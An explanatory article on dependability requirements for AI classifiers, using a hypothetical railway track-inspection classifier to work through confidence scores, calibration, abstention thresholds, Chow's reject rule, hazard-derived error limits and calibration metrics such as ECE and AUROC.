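# Dependability requirements for AI classifiers: confidence, abstention and certification

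## What dependability, confidence and abstention mean for a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph of a rail, it might return "sound", "cracked" or "fastener missing". Other classifiers sort medical images by diagnosis, or network traffic into normal and hostile. Most classifiers learn the task from labelled examples. Most also return a confidence score with each answer, a number usually between 0 and 1 that should indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

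Engineers who put classifiers into trains, cars or medical equipment can use the score to decide whether the rest of the system should act on an answer. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the classifier abstains, which means it withholds the answer and the case goes to a fallback such as a second sensor, a person or a stop. Researchers also call this rejection or omission. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, credit the definition of abstention to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow on character recognition.

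A hypothetical classifier inspects photographs of railway track. It assigns the right class to 9,500 of 10,000 test images and a wrong class to the other 500, so its accuracy is 95%. That figure alone does not establish whether a railway could depend on the classifier.

### Dependability and accuracy

The usual definition of dependability comes from computer engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, first define it as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". They then add a second definition, because the first gives no criterion for a system that sometimes fails, and nearly every system sometimes fails. On the second definition a dependable system avoids service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. (One passage of the paper has "and" where another has "or".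 The "or" is the safer reading: with "and", a system that failed rarely but killed people each time could pass.)

This definition depends on an acceptable limit on failures and on their severity, and accuracy includes neither. Someone has to set the limit by looking at how the classifier will be used. A cracked rail labelled sound may derail a train, while a sound rail labelled cracked wastes a maintenance crew's afternoon, but both errors lower accuracy by the same amount. Avižienis and colleagues would have the engineer sort failures into levels of severity and set a maximum acceptable probability for each level.

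The pattern of the failures matters too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy does not distinguish a system that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. If the track classifier failed only in tunnels, the railway could send people to inspect the tunnels, but it could not target inspections this way if the errors were scattered over the whole network. Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, and found across 15 models that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. It is unclear how far that finding applies to image classifiers, but the point about accuracy does not depend on it.

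An accuracy figure alone also omits the conditions under which it holds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence is valid only while those conditions hold. On its own, "95% accurate" meets none of these requirements, and it leaves out which mistakes count, on which track and in what weather.

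### Where the score comes from

In a typical neural network the last layer produces one raw number per class, a logit, which is larger the better the class fits the image. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. The classifier returns the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the usual confidence score. Suppose an image has logits of 4 for "sound", 1 for "cracked" and 0 for "fastener missing". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 58.3, so the classifier returns "sound" with a score of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94.

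The softmax formula ensures that the scores add up to 1, but not that they match any real-world frequency. Even a photograph of a cow would get a score, possibly a high one. There are other options besides softmax. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) combines up to nine measures of uncertainty. One checks whether a second classifier agrees with the first, and another checks whether the classifier puts similar inputs into the same class.

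### Calibration and ranking ability

A score can be good in two ways, and they are largely independent of each other.

Calibration is agreement between score and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's answer, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the score. In words: of 100 answers scored 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day gave scores well above their accuracy. The newer image models that Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, examined tend to err the other way on familiar kinds of images, with scores that are too low. A user therefore cannot assume even the direction of the error without testing the particular model.

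Ranking ability is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. One measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This probability is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

Two artificial cases show that calibration and usefulness for abstention are separate properties. Suppose the track classifier gave every image a score of 0.95. Since 95% of its answers are right, the score would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for abstention because any threshold would let through either every image or none. Now suppose a well-calibrated score were halved. It would no longer be calibrated, but a threshold of 0.45 would withhold exactly the images that 0.9 withheld before.

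Rabanser and Papernot prove the second case in general, showing that a rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same inputs answered at any given coverage (the share of inputs answered), so the accuracy on those inputs cannot change. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling, a common repair that divides all logits by one constant, clearly improved calibration but hardly improved abstention. Temperature scaling can reorder softmax scores slightly, so its effect on abstention need not be exactly zero. Averaging five separately trained networks reorders the answers much more, and it improved abstention most.

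An engineer who wants to catch many errors with few abstentions therefore needs a classifier whose scores rank well. More generally, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) reduces the performance of a thresholded classifier to the quality of its score as a ranking. Calibration lets someone read a score of 0.9 as nine chances in ten.

### Three things people mean by "confidence"

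So far, "confidence" has meant the score on one answer. The word has two other common meanings, and confusing the three in a requirement can cause serious problems.

Statisticians use "confidence" to describe a test procedure. A railway might demand 95% confidence that the classifier gives wrong answers on fewer than 1% of images, meaning that a classifier that doesn't meet this limit should pass the test no more than one time in twenty. "Statistical assurance" is a clearer name for this. It is unrelated to a score of 0.95 on a particular photograph, and collecting more test images can strengthen it without changing any scores. The two senses often appear together. Rabanser and Papernot, for example, use "confidence score" for the number on an answer and "confidence parameter" for the permitted chance that a statistical bound fails.

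The third kind of confidence is a person's or organisation's trust in the system. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and add that the acceptance may be unthinking, or even unwilling where there is no alternative. Assurance requires better grounds for trust. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) treats assurance as justified confidence that a system has the dependability attributes it needs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses the term for the grounds for believing that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. Both uses are broader than statistical assurance, which provides only some of those grounds.

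Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* that a classifier may deserve this kind of trust without always being correct, provided that the system around it is built to handle its mistakes. The track classifier might give one image a score of 0.6 and have passed a test with 95% statistical assurance, yet the inspector who uses it might still not trust it.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

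A classifier's wrong answer looks the same as a right one. If it labels a cracked rail "sound", the receiving system gets the same output as it would for a sound rail, and that output gives no sign of the error. This is an unsignalled content failure in the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues. An abstention also leaves the system without the answer it needed, but the system can detect the abstention and switch to its fallback. Zoppi and colleagues describe the aim as turning uncontrolled content failures into omissions.

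Khokhar and colleagues note that components in traditional railway systems exchange messages in regular cycles, and that the system treats a component as faulty if it sends nothing for several cycles. This scheme cannot detect even the worst outputs of a classifier that always answers, but if the classifier can abstain, repeated abstentions can lead to a safe stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so abstention has little value there without a different fallback.

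Researchers differ on how to count an abstention. Pan and colleagues, writing about generative models, would count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person. Khokhar and colleagues class rejections as failures, though ones that are easier to manage. The second approach seems more careful for a safety component, because a classifier that abstained on everything would never be wrong but would leave the railway with no automatic inspection.

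*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), groups the usual reasons for abstaining into two kinds. The input may be ambiguous, because the classes overlap or the model cannot separate them, or it may be novel, meaning too different from the training data. A threshold on the classifier's own score is better suited to ambiguity, because novel inputs, like the cow, can score high.

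The threshold is a design choice. Khokhar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a piece of network data as normal with a score of 0.91. The system withholds this answer if the threshold is 0.99 but passes it on if the threshold is 0.9 or 0.7. Raising the threshold generally reduces wrong answers but increases abstentions, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) presents the choice as a balance between the two.

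### The four outcomes

Once a classifier can abstain, each input has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the classifier answered and whether its answer was, or would have been, right. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, divide a test set in this way, and so do Zoppi and Khokhar with their colleagues. With a threshold of 0.9, the track classifier answers 9,000 of its 10,000 images:

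| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answered | a = 8,940 | b = 60 | 9,000 |
| Withheld | c = 560 | d = 440 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | N = 10,000 |

To fill in the lower row, the engineer has to record the withheld answers during a test and compare them with the correct ones. The engineer can then calculate the rates by division.

| Rate | Formula | Track classifier |
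|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy without abstention | (a + c) / N | 95% |
| Abstention rate | (c + d) / N | 10% |
| Coverage | (a + b) / N | 90% |
| Residual error rate | b / N | 0.6% |
| Selective error | b / (a + b) | 0.67% |
| Unnecessary abstentions, as a share of all inputs | c / N | 5.6% |
| Fall in errors | d / (b + d) | 88% |

The classifier still gets 500 images wrong, but 440 of those wrong answers no longer reach the rest of the system, which accounts for the 88% fall. Another 560 right answers are withheld along with them. If the score had ranked the images perfectly, all 500 wrong answers would have been at the bottom, and withholding only those 500 images would have removed every error.

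If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the selective error at or below 10%. The actual error is usually much lower because most answered images score well above 0.9. In the table, it is 0.67%.

The residual error rate divides the 60 mistakes by all 10,000 images, while the selective error divides them by only the images the classifier answered, so the residual error rate equals the selective error multiplied by coverage. The two are nearly equal at 90% coverage but not at low coverage. A classifier that answered only 100 of the 10,000 images and got 50 of them wrong would have a residual error rate of 0.5%, better than the track classifier's, although half of its answers were wrong. A limit on "the error rate" is therefore open to abuse if it does not name the denominator, and even a well-stated limit on residual errors also needs a limit on abstentions.

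Whether abstaining at 0.9 is worthwhile depends on how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer. Condessa and colleagues propose a measure called classification quality, (a + d) / N, which is the share of cases where the classifier either gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. The track classifier scores 93.8%, lower than the 95% it would score without abstention, because the measure treats withholding a right answer as being as bad as giving a wrong one. Few railways would consider the two equally bad. Condessa and colleagues also allow a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and some fraction of 1 for an abstention. The total penalty on the test set is then 500 without abstention and 60 plus 1,000 times the fraction with it, so abstaining at 0.9 reduces the total as long as the penalty for an abstention is less than 44% of the penalty for a wrong answer.

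That sum still counts every wrong answer equally. The 60 that remain could all be sound rails labelled cracked or all be cracked rails labelled sound, and the table would look the same. A railway needs to find out which they are to know whether 0.6% is acceptable.

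## From an operational hazard to limits on wrong answers and abstentions

Labelling a cracked rail as sound does different harm from labelling a sound rail as cracked, so the two errors need separate limits. Engineers derive these limits by starting with the accident they want to prevent and working back through the other safeguards to the number of mistakes the classifier may make. In automated driving, this derivation is often missing. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, argue that safety cases there set requirements for the whole vehicle, that proposals for assuring perception components start from the component, and that no argument connects the two.

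### Naming the hazard

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. One method it describes for finding hazards is to ask what might happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For the track classifier, the dangerous output is a wrong answer of "sound" for a defective rail. If the classifier gives no answer, somebody else just has to judge the rail. The hazard is therefore a train running over a defect that inspection missed.

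The railway then has to decide how often it can tolerate this. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) lists three sources for this criterion: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting. These sources can give very different numbers. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, which might suggest a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought a tenfold improvement "nowhere near good enough", and they find a target 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible.

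Railway standards express the criterion as a tolerable hazard rate per hour for each function. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom (2026), sets out the four safety integrity levels (SIL), which range from SIL 1, requiring a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, to SIL 4, requiring a rate below 10⁻⁸. The paper states that the 80–99% accuracy AI models typically aim for falls short of these rates, and that railways now use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical. The comparison is loose because accuracy is a rate per image, while the standards use a rate per hour. Converting one into the other requires counting how often the classifier faces the dangerous case.

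### Working down to the classifier

Suppose that the railway takes one million images a year and that 5,000 of them show a dangerous defect. It can tolerate five undetected defects a year. A second inspection, by a different method, catches 90% of the defects that the classifier misses. If the classifier misses $m$ defects, then

$$m \times (1 - 0.9) \le 5, \quad \text{so} \quad m \le 50.$$

The classifier may pass 50 of the 5,000 defects as sound, or 1%. The denominator is the 5,000 defects, because a sound rail gives the classifier no opportunity to miss one. (Five a year is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, looser than SIL 1. A railway that gave this inspection a safety integrity level would need a much stricter target.)

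The limit applies to defects that the classifier labels as sound without any warning. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) similarly states its sample target for a component as a probability below 0.002 of a safety-related failure "without a warning". Defects on which the classifier abstains go to the fallback, and any that the fallback misses also count toward the allowance of 50.

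In a larger system, the engineer divides the allowance using a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause the hazard. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes how the engineer assigns a probability to the event at the top of the tree and takes the machine-learning component's share as that component's target.

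*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a target for single images from a system-level safety target. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree from an earlier study allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the classifier misses. Assumptions about the number of signs and the length of a flight halve this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

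The system takes 12 images as it approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the classifier detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the classifier misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same probability $p$ of a miss, independently of the others, the requirement is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i} < 2 \times 10^{-4}.$$

This holds for $p$ up to about 0.124, and Pai sets the limit at 0.1. A system that is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000 can therefore use a classifier that misses one image in ten, as long as the misses are independent.

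### When barriers miss the same cases

Successive images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges, because they show nearly the same scene. In the extreme case, a classifier that misses a sign in one image misses it in all 12. The system would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target, even though the classifier met its per-image limit. Pai argues that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify all of them, including the one per taxi operation, on realistic sequences. That is a fair defence as long as nobody treats the per-image figure as sufficient.

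The same problem affects the railway's two inspections. The calculation assumes that the second inspection catches 90% of the defects the classifier misses, and the limit changes quickly if the true figure is lower.

| Classifier's misses caught by second inspection | Undetected defects a year if the classifier misses 50 | Misses the classifier may make | Share of 5,000 defects |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
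| 90% | 5 | 50 | 1% |
| 50% | 25 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 0% | 50 | 5 | 0.1% |

A 90% catch rate over all defects does not justify the first row. A second inspection with that rate misses 500 of the 5,000 defects, and those could include all 50 that the classifier missed. The railway has to measure the second inspection's catch rate on the defects the classifier missed.

There are good reasons to expect an overlap. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites a finding from the 1980s that programs written by separate teams to the same specification tended to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found something similar in classifiers trained on the same photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common design for images, correlated strongly with each other but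 only weakly with those of other kinds of model. They used small training sets and did not tune the models for accuracy, so the size of the effect may differ in a finished product. Still, the result favours a second inspection that works on a different principle, such as ultrasound.

A human inspector is not necessarily independent of the classifier either. In a presentation on layers of protection, HSE (2016), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that demonstrating the independence of an operator's tasks is problematic. If the inspector works from the same photographs as the classifier, blur that makes the classifier fail will make the inspector fail too.

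A design for a driverless freight train shows how much can depend on independence. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) define the hazard as a report of "no obstacle" when there is one, and set its tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assume that the detector meets an obstacle, or an image too poor to judge, twice in 24 hours, so it may miss only about one case in 830,000. By their reading of the published figures, image classifiers still miss at least 2%.

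Their solution is to combine six channels in three modules of two. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, a module misses 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%. The chance that all three modules miss the same obstacle is 0.0016³, and at two cases a day the hazard rate is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, almost 300 times better than the target. (One module alone would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ by the same formula, though the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵.)

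But the detector would exceed its limit if only one in a thousand of a module's misses involved an obstacle that defeated all three modules. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to check the independence of two channels by testing whether the pixels that decided their answers are statistically related. This test is weaker than the calculation needs, because a grey tarpaulin on grey ballast could defeat both channels whichever pixels they used.

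### Why accuracy hides the limit

A program that labelled every one of the million images "sound" would be 99.5% accurate and miss all 5,000 defects. The limit of 50 misses is 0.005% of all images, too small to show in an accuracy figure, which people usually quote to one decimal place.

At a threshold of 0.9, the tested classifier let through 60 wrong answers in 10,000 images, a rate that would produce 6,000 a year. The classifier would meet its limit if 50 of those were missed defects and 5,950 were false alarms, but it would exceed the limit tenfold if 500 were missed defects, even though the residual error rate would be the same. A random sample of 10,000 images would contain only about 50 defects, so even a full breakdown of the test results could not prove that the classifier meets the limit.

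*Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (Bouketta, Niar and Ouarnoughi, 2026) reviews 68 studies and describes the rarity of safety-critical faults as a recurring difficulty. It calls for evaluation beyond standard accuracy. For the track classifier, the evaluation must at least report the miss rate for each dangerous class and the number of defects used to calculate it.

### Chow's rule

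A classifier could meet the limit on missed defects by withholding every answer, so that limit alone does not determine how many answers it should withhold. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (C.-K. Chow, 1970) gives the standard way to weigh wrong answers against withheld ones.

Let a wrong answer cost $C$, an abstention $c$ and a right answer nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it costs $(1-p)C$ on average, while withholding it costs $c$. Answering is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

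$$(1-p)\,C \le c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c}{C}.$$

If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as an abstention, the threshold is 0.9. At a hundred to one it is 0.99.

If an abstention in the track test carries a penalty of 1 point and a wrong answer 10, the 500 wrong answers made without abstention add up to 5,000 points. With a threshold of 0.9, the 60 remaining wrong answers add 600 points and the 1,000 abstentions add 1,000, for a total of 1,600. If the score is calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower total. About ten of every 100 answers scored at 0.9 are wrong, so withholding all 100 adds 100 points for abstentions and removes about 100 for wrong answers. Abstaining therefore lowers the total for images scored below 0.9 and raises it for images scored above 0.9.

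Chow's rule sets a stricter standard than the earlier comparison, which showed only that a threshold of 0.9 was better than never abstaining as long as an abstention was less than 44% as bad as a wrong answer. If an abstention is 40% as bad, 0.9 is still better than never abstaining, but Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.6, which should reduce the total harm further.

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, and costs that are known and constant. In *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) object that the exact probability is generally unknown and that the costs may be neither known nor constant. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities are wrong. However, an error in the estimate changes the decision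 only if it moves an answer across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

### Unequal and unknown costs

On the railway, some wrong answers cost more than others, although the analysis so far has treated them alike. Suppose a missed defect costs 1,000 units, a false alarm five, and an abstention one, because a person then looks at the photograph. If an image has probability $q$ of showing a defect, the answer "sound" costs $1000q$ on average and the answer "defect" costs $5(1-q)$. Comparing each with the cost of abstaining gives two thresholds. The classifier should answer "sound" only if the probability of a sound rail is at least 0.999, and "defect" only if the probability of a defect is at least 0.8. Otherwise it should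 abstain.

A single threshold can fail completely when defects are rare. One image in 200 shows a defect, so a classifier that labelled every image "sound" with a score of 0.995 would be perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.99 would accept all one million answers and miss all 5,000 defects. The threshold of 0.999 for "sound" would withhold all the answers.

The cost of abstaining can also depend on the input $x$. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost $c(x)$, which makes the threshold $1 - c(x)$ when a wrong answer costs 1. If someone has to travel to a remote line to check a withheld image, abstaining there costs more and the threshold falls. The rule would then accept more wrong answers on remote lines because checking images there is inconvenient. Minimizing total cost therefore can't replace a limit derived from the hazard, which has to take precedence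 where Chow's thresholds would let through more than 50 defects.

Often nobody can state the costs. *MOBA* (2019) gives the example of medicine, where misdiagnoses and missed diagnoses both cause suffering and their costs are usually unknown and unequal. It describes two methods that replace part of the cost model with a limit. One caps the abstention rate and minimises the cost of the remaining errors, while the other sets performance limits for each class and minimises the abstention rate. Both still need the costs of the different errors, or at least their ratio. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids this by capping the abstention rate of each class and then looking for the best ranking ability within the caps.

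A railway that cannot put a price on a derailment can still set a limit of 50 missed defects and look for the threshold that meets it with the fewest abstentions. But its choice of limit still implies a price for a missed defect. If going from 60 missed defects to 50 takes 20,000 more abstentions, the railway accepts 2,000 more abstentions for each additional defect it catches, and it should know that number when it sets the limit.

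### What an abstention costs depends on the fallback

At the threshold of 0.9, the track classifier abstains on 10% of images, which is 100,000 abstentions a year, or about 274 a day. If a person checks the photograph after each abstention, enough staff may be able to manage this. If the classifier were on a train and every abstention stopped it, 274 stops a day would be far too many. A railway that accepted one stop a week would have to limit abstentions to 52 in a million images, or 0.0052%. The abstention limit therefore has to be derived separately, from the number of interruptions the operation can tolerate.

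Time also matters. Khokhar and colleagues consider an occasional abstention on a traffic sign acceptable if the car recognises the sign correctly in time to brake or steer away. Pai's taxiing aircraft moves at 15.4 metres a second and has to detect the sign within 85 metres. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves only 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. If the classifier abstained on seven of them, the aircraft would have no room left to stop safely.

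That aircraft can stop when its classifier abstains, but one in flight has to switch to something else, such as another sensor or a simpler form of control that does not need the classifier. If there is nothing to switch to, an abstention may do as much harm as a wrong answer. In that case $c = C$ in Chow's rule, which gives a threshold of zero, so the classifier should always answer. A designer who demands a high threshold without providing a fallback may only replace wrong answers with equally harmful abstentions.

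Even a good fallback can fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but adds the hazard that the system may not work. They class a train that halts after a fault as a safe failure, though it still causes a loss. Halting in a smoke-filled tunnel might not be safe, so the hazard analysis has to cover the places where the train could stop.

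### Safety against availability

Withholding correct answers for safety makes the service less available, and the freight train design gives up quite a lot of availability this way. Its voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree, and each module reports an obstacle if either of its two channels does, so a false report from any of the six channels can stop the train. If each channel independently gave a false report in one of every 1,000 checks of clear track, the train would brake on about 0.6% of those checks. Gleirscher and colleagues do not calculate this rate, because their model presents the detector with obstacles and degraded images but never with clear track. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work, and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic because they omit them.

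A loss of availability can itself become dangerous, so the conflict is not always between safety and convenience. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds, which is a form of abstention. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests came in a concentrated spike. This created a backlog that delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a later public hearing, records that the surge also delayed answers on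 Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution, and by its account they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The episode shows a limitation of Chow's rule, which assigns the same penalty to the thousandth abstention as to the first. When abstentions share a cause, they occur together, and each one makes the others more harmful. A yearly abstention rate doesn't show this clustering. The track classifier could abstain on no more than 10% of images over the year and still abstain on most images during a week of snow, so the railway also needs a limit on abstentions per hour or per day.

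Sometimes no threshold can meet both limits, as when the classifier must abstain on 30% of images to keep missed defects at 50 but the fallback can handle only 10%. The railway could look for a classifier whose score better separates right answers from wrong ones, or use this one only on track where it performs well. It could also increase the fallback's capacity, or strengthen the second inspection so that the classifier may miss more defects. Tolerating more than five undetected defects a year would also relax the limit on missed defects, but that is a decision about acceptable risk, and the engineer who adjusts the threshold should not be the one to make it.

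## Testing whether the confidence score can be trusted

A threshold is only as reliable as the score it applies to. To test the score, the railway runs the track classifier on images whose correct classes are known. It then measures the score's calibration and ranking ability separately, because a score can do well on one and poorly on the other.

### Setting data aside

The engineer needs three sets of labelled images: one to train the classifier, one to adjust its score and one to test the result. The test set must be separate because an adjustment nearly always looks good on the images used to make it. Hekler and colleagues split the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and adjusted scores on a random tenth and tested on the rest. A random split is not enough for track images, because two photographs taken a metre apart show nearly the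 same rail. Each stretch of line should go entirely into one set.

The labels themselves may be doubtful. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods of adjusting scores assume each image has one certain label. If three inspectors call a faint line a crack and two call it a scratch, a test with a single label counts "cracked" as fully correct, although 0.6 might be the fairest score for that answer. The paper's method instead adjusts scores to match the spread of the annotators' labels.

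### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram groups the answers by score and plots the share that are right in each group against the group's mean score. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. These are the numbers behind the diagram for the 10,000 test images, none of which scored below 0.4:

| Score | Images | Mean score | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
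|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.40–0.50 | 100 | 0.450 | 35 | 0.350 | 0.100 |
| 0.50–0.60 | 200 | 0.550 | 80 | 0.400 | 0.150 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 200 | 0.650 | 100 | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 200 | 0.750 | 125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 300 | 0.850 | 220 | 0.733 | 0.117 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 500 | 0.930 | 455 | 0.910 | 0.020 |
| 0.95–1.00 | 8,500 | 0.988 | 8,485 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

The first six points lie below the diagonal and the last lies above it, so the classifier is overconfident on difficult images and slightly underconfident on easy ones. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many images each point represents. Here the last point represents 85% of the images and the first 1%, so the engineer should print the counts beside the diagram.

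Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_m - \text{mean score}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of images in group $m$, usually called a bin. For the track classifier, the ECE is 0.0225, so the score is off by about two percentage points on average. The largest gap, known as the maximum calibration error, is 0.15. Guo and colleagues suggest this second measure for high-risk uses. It is useful here because a buyer who saw only the ECE would not guess that answers with scores around 0.65 are right half the time.

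### Measuring ranking ability

The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random right answer has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. The 9,500 right answers and 500 wrong ones make 4.75 million pairs. If two answers in the same row of the table count as a tie, and each tie counts as half a win, the right answer wins 96% of the pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96.

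The risk-coverage curve is more directly useful for choosing a threshold. It plots the selective error at each level of coverage.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers let through | Selective error | Selective error with a perfect ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 85% | 15 | 0.18% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 60 | 0.67% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 93% | 140 | 1.5% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 215 | 2.3% | 0% |
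| 0.50 | 99% | 435 | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| None | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 would prevent another 45 wrong answers but cause 500 more abstentions. The curve counts every mistake equally, so the railway should also plot a separate curve for missed defects.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective error over all levels of coverage. It falls when the classifier becomes more accurate, even if the confidence ranking stays the same. Researchers isolate the ranking by subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would give. AUROC ignores accuracy altogether, and Rabanser and Papernot note that it can therefore put two classifiers in the opposite order from AURC. When the two measures disagree, the choice of classifier should depend on the selective error at the coverage the railway will use.

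### Good calibration with useless ranking, and the reverse

The constant score of 0.95 described earlier has an ECE of exactly 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its risk-coverage curve is flat at 5%.

Halving all the track classifier's scores raises the ECE from 0.02 to 0.47. The AUROC stays at 0.96 and the risk-coverage curve does not change, because halving the scores does not change how they rank the images.

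Suppose the constant score changes slightly, so that right answers score 0.951 and wrong ones 0.949. A threshold of 0.95 now removes every error, yet the ECE, if computed separately for each exact score, jumps from 0 to 0.094. This is because accuracy is 100% at 0.951 and 0% at 0.949, and neither matches the score. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) identifies such jumps as an obstacle to estimating ECE from a finite sample, and studies a smoothed measure that avoids them.

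### Weaknesses of expected calibration error

The ECE depends on how the images are binned. If the engineer put all 10,000 track images into one bin, the mean score would be 0.9555, the accuracy 0.95 and the ECE only 0.0055, a quarter of the ECE from seven bins, because overconfidence on hard images would offset underconfidence on easy ones. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that this cancellation can only make the true error look smaller.

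Narrow bins each contain few images, so their gaps are partly due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated score would typically show a gap of about 0.04 in a bin of 100 images with scores near 0.45. By the same paper's formula for small errors, a test with four times as many bins needs about twice as many images to detect the same miscalibration. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example with nine answers in which going from five bins to ten leaves half of the bins empty. It also reports that bins with equal numbers of images give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

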